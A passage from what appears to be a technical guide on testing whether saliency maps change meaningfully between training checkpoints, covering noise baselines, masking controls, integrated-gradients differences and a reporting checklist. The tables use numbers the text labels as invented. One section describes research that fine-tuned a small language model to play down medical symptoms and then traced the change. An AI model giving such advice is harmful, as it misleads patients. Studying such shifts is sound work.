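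The proof concerns retraining. Checkpoints from one run share a history, so their feature rankings should flip less often than those of retrained models. Training can still shift weight between near-duplicate features with little loss of accuracy. This matters if the features no longer vary together in use, as with an applicant who has a high income and large debts. Testing both checkpoints on such applicants shows whether the shift changes the predictions.

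If neither noise nor redundancy explains the low agreement, the model may have changed which evidence it uses for the prediction. That could be an improvement, such as when it stops relying on a scanner label and starts relying on the lungs.

### A constructed example

In this example with invented numbers, a team compares the saliency maps of an X-ray classifier at epochs 8 and 9, using only images whose prediction stays the same. All values are average Spearman correlations. The last column compares the epoch 8 maps with those of a network with random weights.

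| Method | Epochs 8 and 9 | Repeat run, epoch 8 | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Grad-CAM's agreement of 0.93 is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because an untrained network reaches 0.88. Most of the agreement could come from the smoothness of the maps or the layout of a chest X-ray, so we can infer little from it about the effect of training.

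LIME has the lowest agreement, but most of its drift is noise. Two runs on the same checkpoint have a correlation of only 0.58, compared with 0.55 for runs on checkpoints from different epochs. If the random samples are independent and repeat runs at epoch 9 agree equally well, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.55/0.58, or 0.95. The margin of error of 0.02 on the 0.55 gives a range of 0.91 to 0.98.

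The result for integrated gradients, 0.62, is the clearest sign of change because the method has no sampling noise and the value is far from both references. The gradients along the path from the black image to the X-ray have changed. This change might affect only the model's response to the dim images on that path, or it might reorder thousands of pixels with nearly equal scores.

These results are compatible because LIME scores whole superpixels, so attribution could have moved between pixels within each superpixel while the totals stayed about the same. Averaging the integrated-gradients scores over LIME's superpixels would test this. The team would have to average the randomised network's maps in the same way, since averaging can raise both correlations.

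### Follow-up tests

Masking tests whether the network's behaviour changed along with its map. Take the regions that left the top ten between the two epochs and those that entered it, cover each set in turn, and measure the drop in the class score at both checkpoints. Here is an invented result:

| Covered regions | Drop in logit, epoch 8 | Drop in logit, epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Left the top ten | 1.2 | 0.3 |
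| Entered the top ten | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This pattern supports the maps, because each set mattered more at the epoch when it ranked highly. If the drops had been the same at both epochs, the new ranking would probably have come from the explanation method.

The random row is essential because covering anything may lower the score. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* averages over 20 random orders of removal. It replaces removed values with the feature's average and, separately, with a value drawn at random from the training data. It includes the random draw because 43 of its 47 features are yes-or-no indicators, and an average such as 0.3 never occurs in a real shipment.

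Masking features one at a time can miss redundant features, because the unmasked ones still support the prediction. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) therefore includes a test that replaces the top features together.

A common objection to masking is that the network was not trained on masked inputs. Retraining without the masked features, as Cai and colleagues did, doesn't help here, because the retrained network is neither of the two checkpoints being compared.

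Another check is to use a second explanation method that works differently from the first. The two Grad-CAM variants that Elangovan and Ting compared use the same layer, so integrated gradients and LIME would be a more independent pair. If both show attribution moving away from the same region, the shift is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

It also helps to look at the images with the lowest agreement, mixed with randomly chosen ones and without epoch labels, so that viewers do not just find what they expect. If a label in the corner keeps appearing in the changed maps, the spurious score from Adebayo and colleagues can test whether the network relies on it, without using any maps. They take images that lack the suspected signal and that the network does not assign to the associated class, add the signal, and measure the share that switches to that class. They call a network "spurious"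 if the share is above 85% and "normal" if it is below 10%. Computing this share at every checkpoint would show when the network learned the shortcut, even if the maps never changed.

### Explaining the difference between two models

An agreement score does not show where a map changed. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, argue that explanations should target the difference between two checkpoints rather than either one alone. Their ten requirements include matched conditions, robustness to rephrased prompts, and placebo controls, which separate the change of interest from the general drift of training.

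One experiment compared a small language model before and after fine-tuning that made it give harmful medical advice, such as playing down symptoms. For both models, the researchers computed integrated gradients for the log-likelihood of the original model's answer, then subtracted one map from the other. In a representative prompt, the fine-tuned model gave more weight to words such as "mild" and "headache" than the original did.

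This was only preliminary evidence, since they used 15 prompts. They then found the layer where the two models differed most and replaced its output in the fine-tuned model with the original model's output. The fine-tuned model's answers became more like the original model's, which is stronger evidence than the saliency maps.

For integrated gradients, subtracting the maps of models *f*_A and *f*_B is the same as explaining a single model whose output is *f*_B − *f*_A. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so

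$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f_B-f_A)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\Big(\frac{\partial f_B}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial f_A}{\partial x_i}\Big)d\alpha=\mathrm{IG}_i(f_B)-\mathrm{IG}_i(f_A)$$

with both derivatives taken at the same point on the path. The subtracted scores add up to the change in output for the input minus the change for the baseline. Exact SHAP values have the same property if the background examples are fixed. Each value is a fixed weighted sum of average outputs, and the averages subtract too.

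Fine-tuning a language model may also change its embeddings, so the input differs between checkpoints. The result still holds if the baseline is all zeros and the scores are summed over each token's embedding dimensions. Each token's score then measures the effect of scaling its embedding by a factor that goes from 0 to 1, which means the same thing in both models.

Grad-CAM is different because it needs a layer, and *f*_B − *f*_A has no single layer. One could run the networks side by side and treat their two layers as one. Subtracting model A's map from model B's would then give the correct map for *f*_B − *f*_A before the ReLU, but not after it. If a cell has a value of −2 for model A and 1 for model B, the difference is 3, but subtracting the finished maps gives 1 − 0 = 1. Taking absolute values before subtracting causes the same problem for any method.

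Hemmat and Fatemi subtracted one model's map from the other's for 45 pairs of classical models, such as random forests and support vector machines. They scored each feature by how much the output dropped when they replaced it with a typical value. Subtracting two models' scores for a feature also gives exactly the score for the difference between their outputs. However, the scores need not add up to the output change, so the paper reports the gap.

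In five pairs, the gap was zero and the top ten features were identical. The paper presents this as a successful check on minor updates, but the two models in each pair were almost certainly the same. For instance, one pair of random forests differed only in whether each split considered the square root or the base-2 logarithm of the number of columns. With 13 columns, both round down to 3. A harder placebo test would compare two checkpoints with different weights but nearly the same behaviour.

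### A reporting checklist

Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest that companies publish "checkpoint cards" that document each update, the changes found and what remains unknown. For a study of saliency maps across training, such a record would include:

1. The step number of every checkpoint, and any change in learning rate, data or frozen layers between them.
2. The number and source of the probe inputs, their class balance, and whether any contain a suspected shortcut.
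3. The class explained at each checkpoint, and whether the maps explain its logit or its probability.
4. The explanation method, software version and all fixed settings, including baselines, background examples and random seeds.
5. Every step from raw scores to final map, such as absolute values, pooling and the merging of redundant features.
6. The formula of the agreement score, with the treatment of ties, the value of *k* and the number of undefined scores.
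7. Agreement between repeat runs, with a randomised or pretrained network, and between different inputs.
8. Agreement for all inputs, for those that keep their prediction and for those that change it, with the size of each group.
9. The spread across inputs and across training runs, reported separately.
10. The full matrix of checkpoints, or at least both the successive and the anchored scores.
11. The results of masking, with a random control, and of a second explanation method.
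12. The raw maps, so that others can compute a different score.
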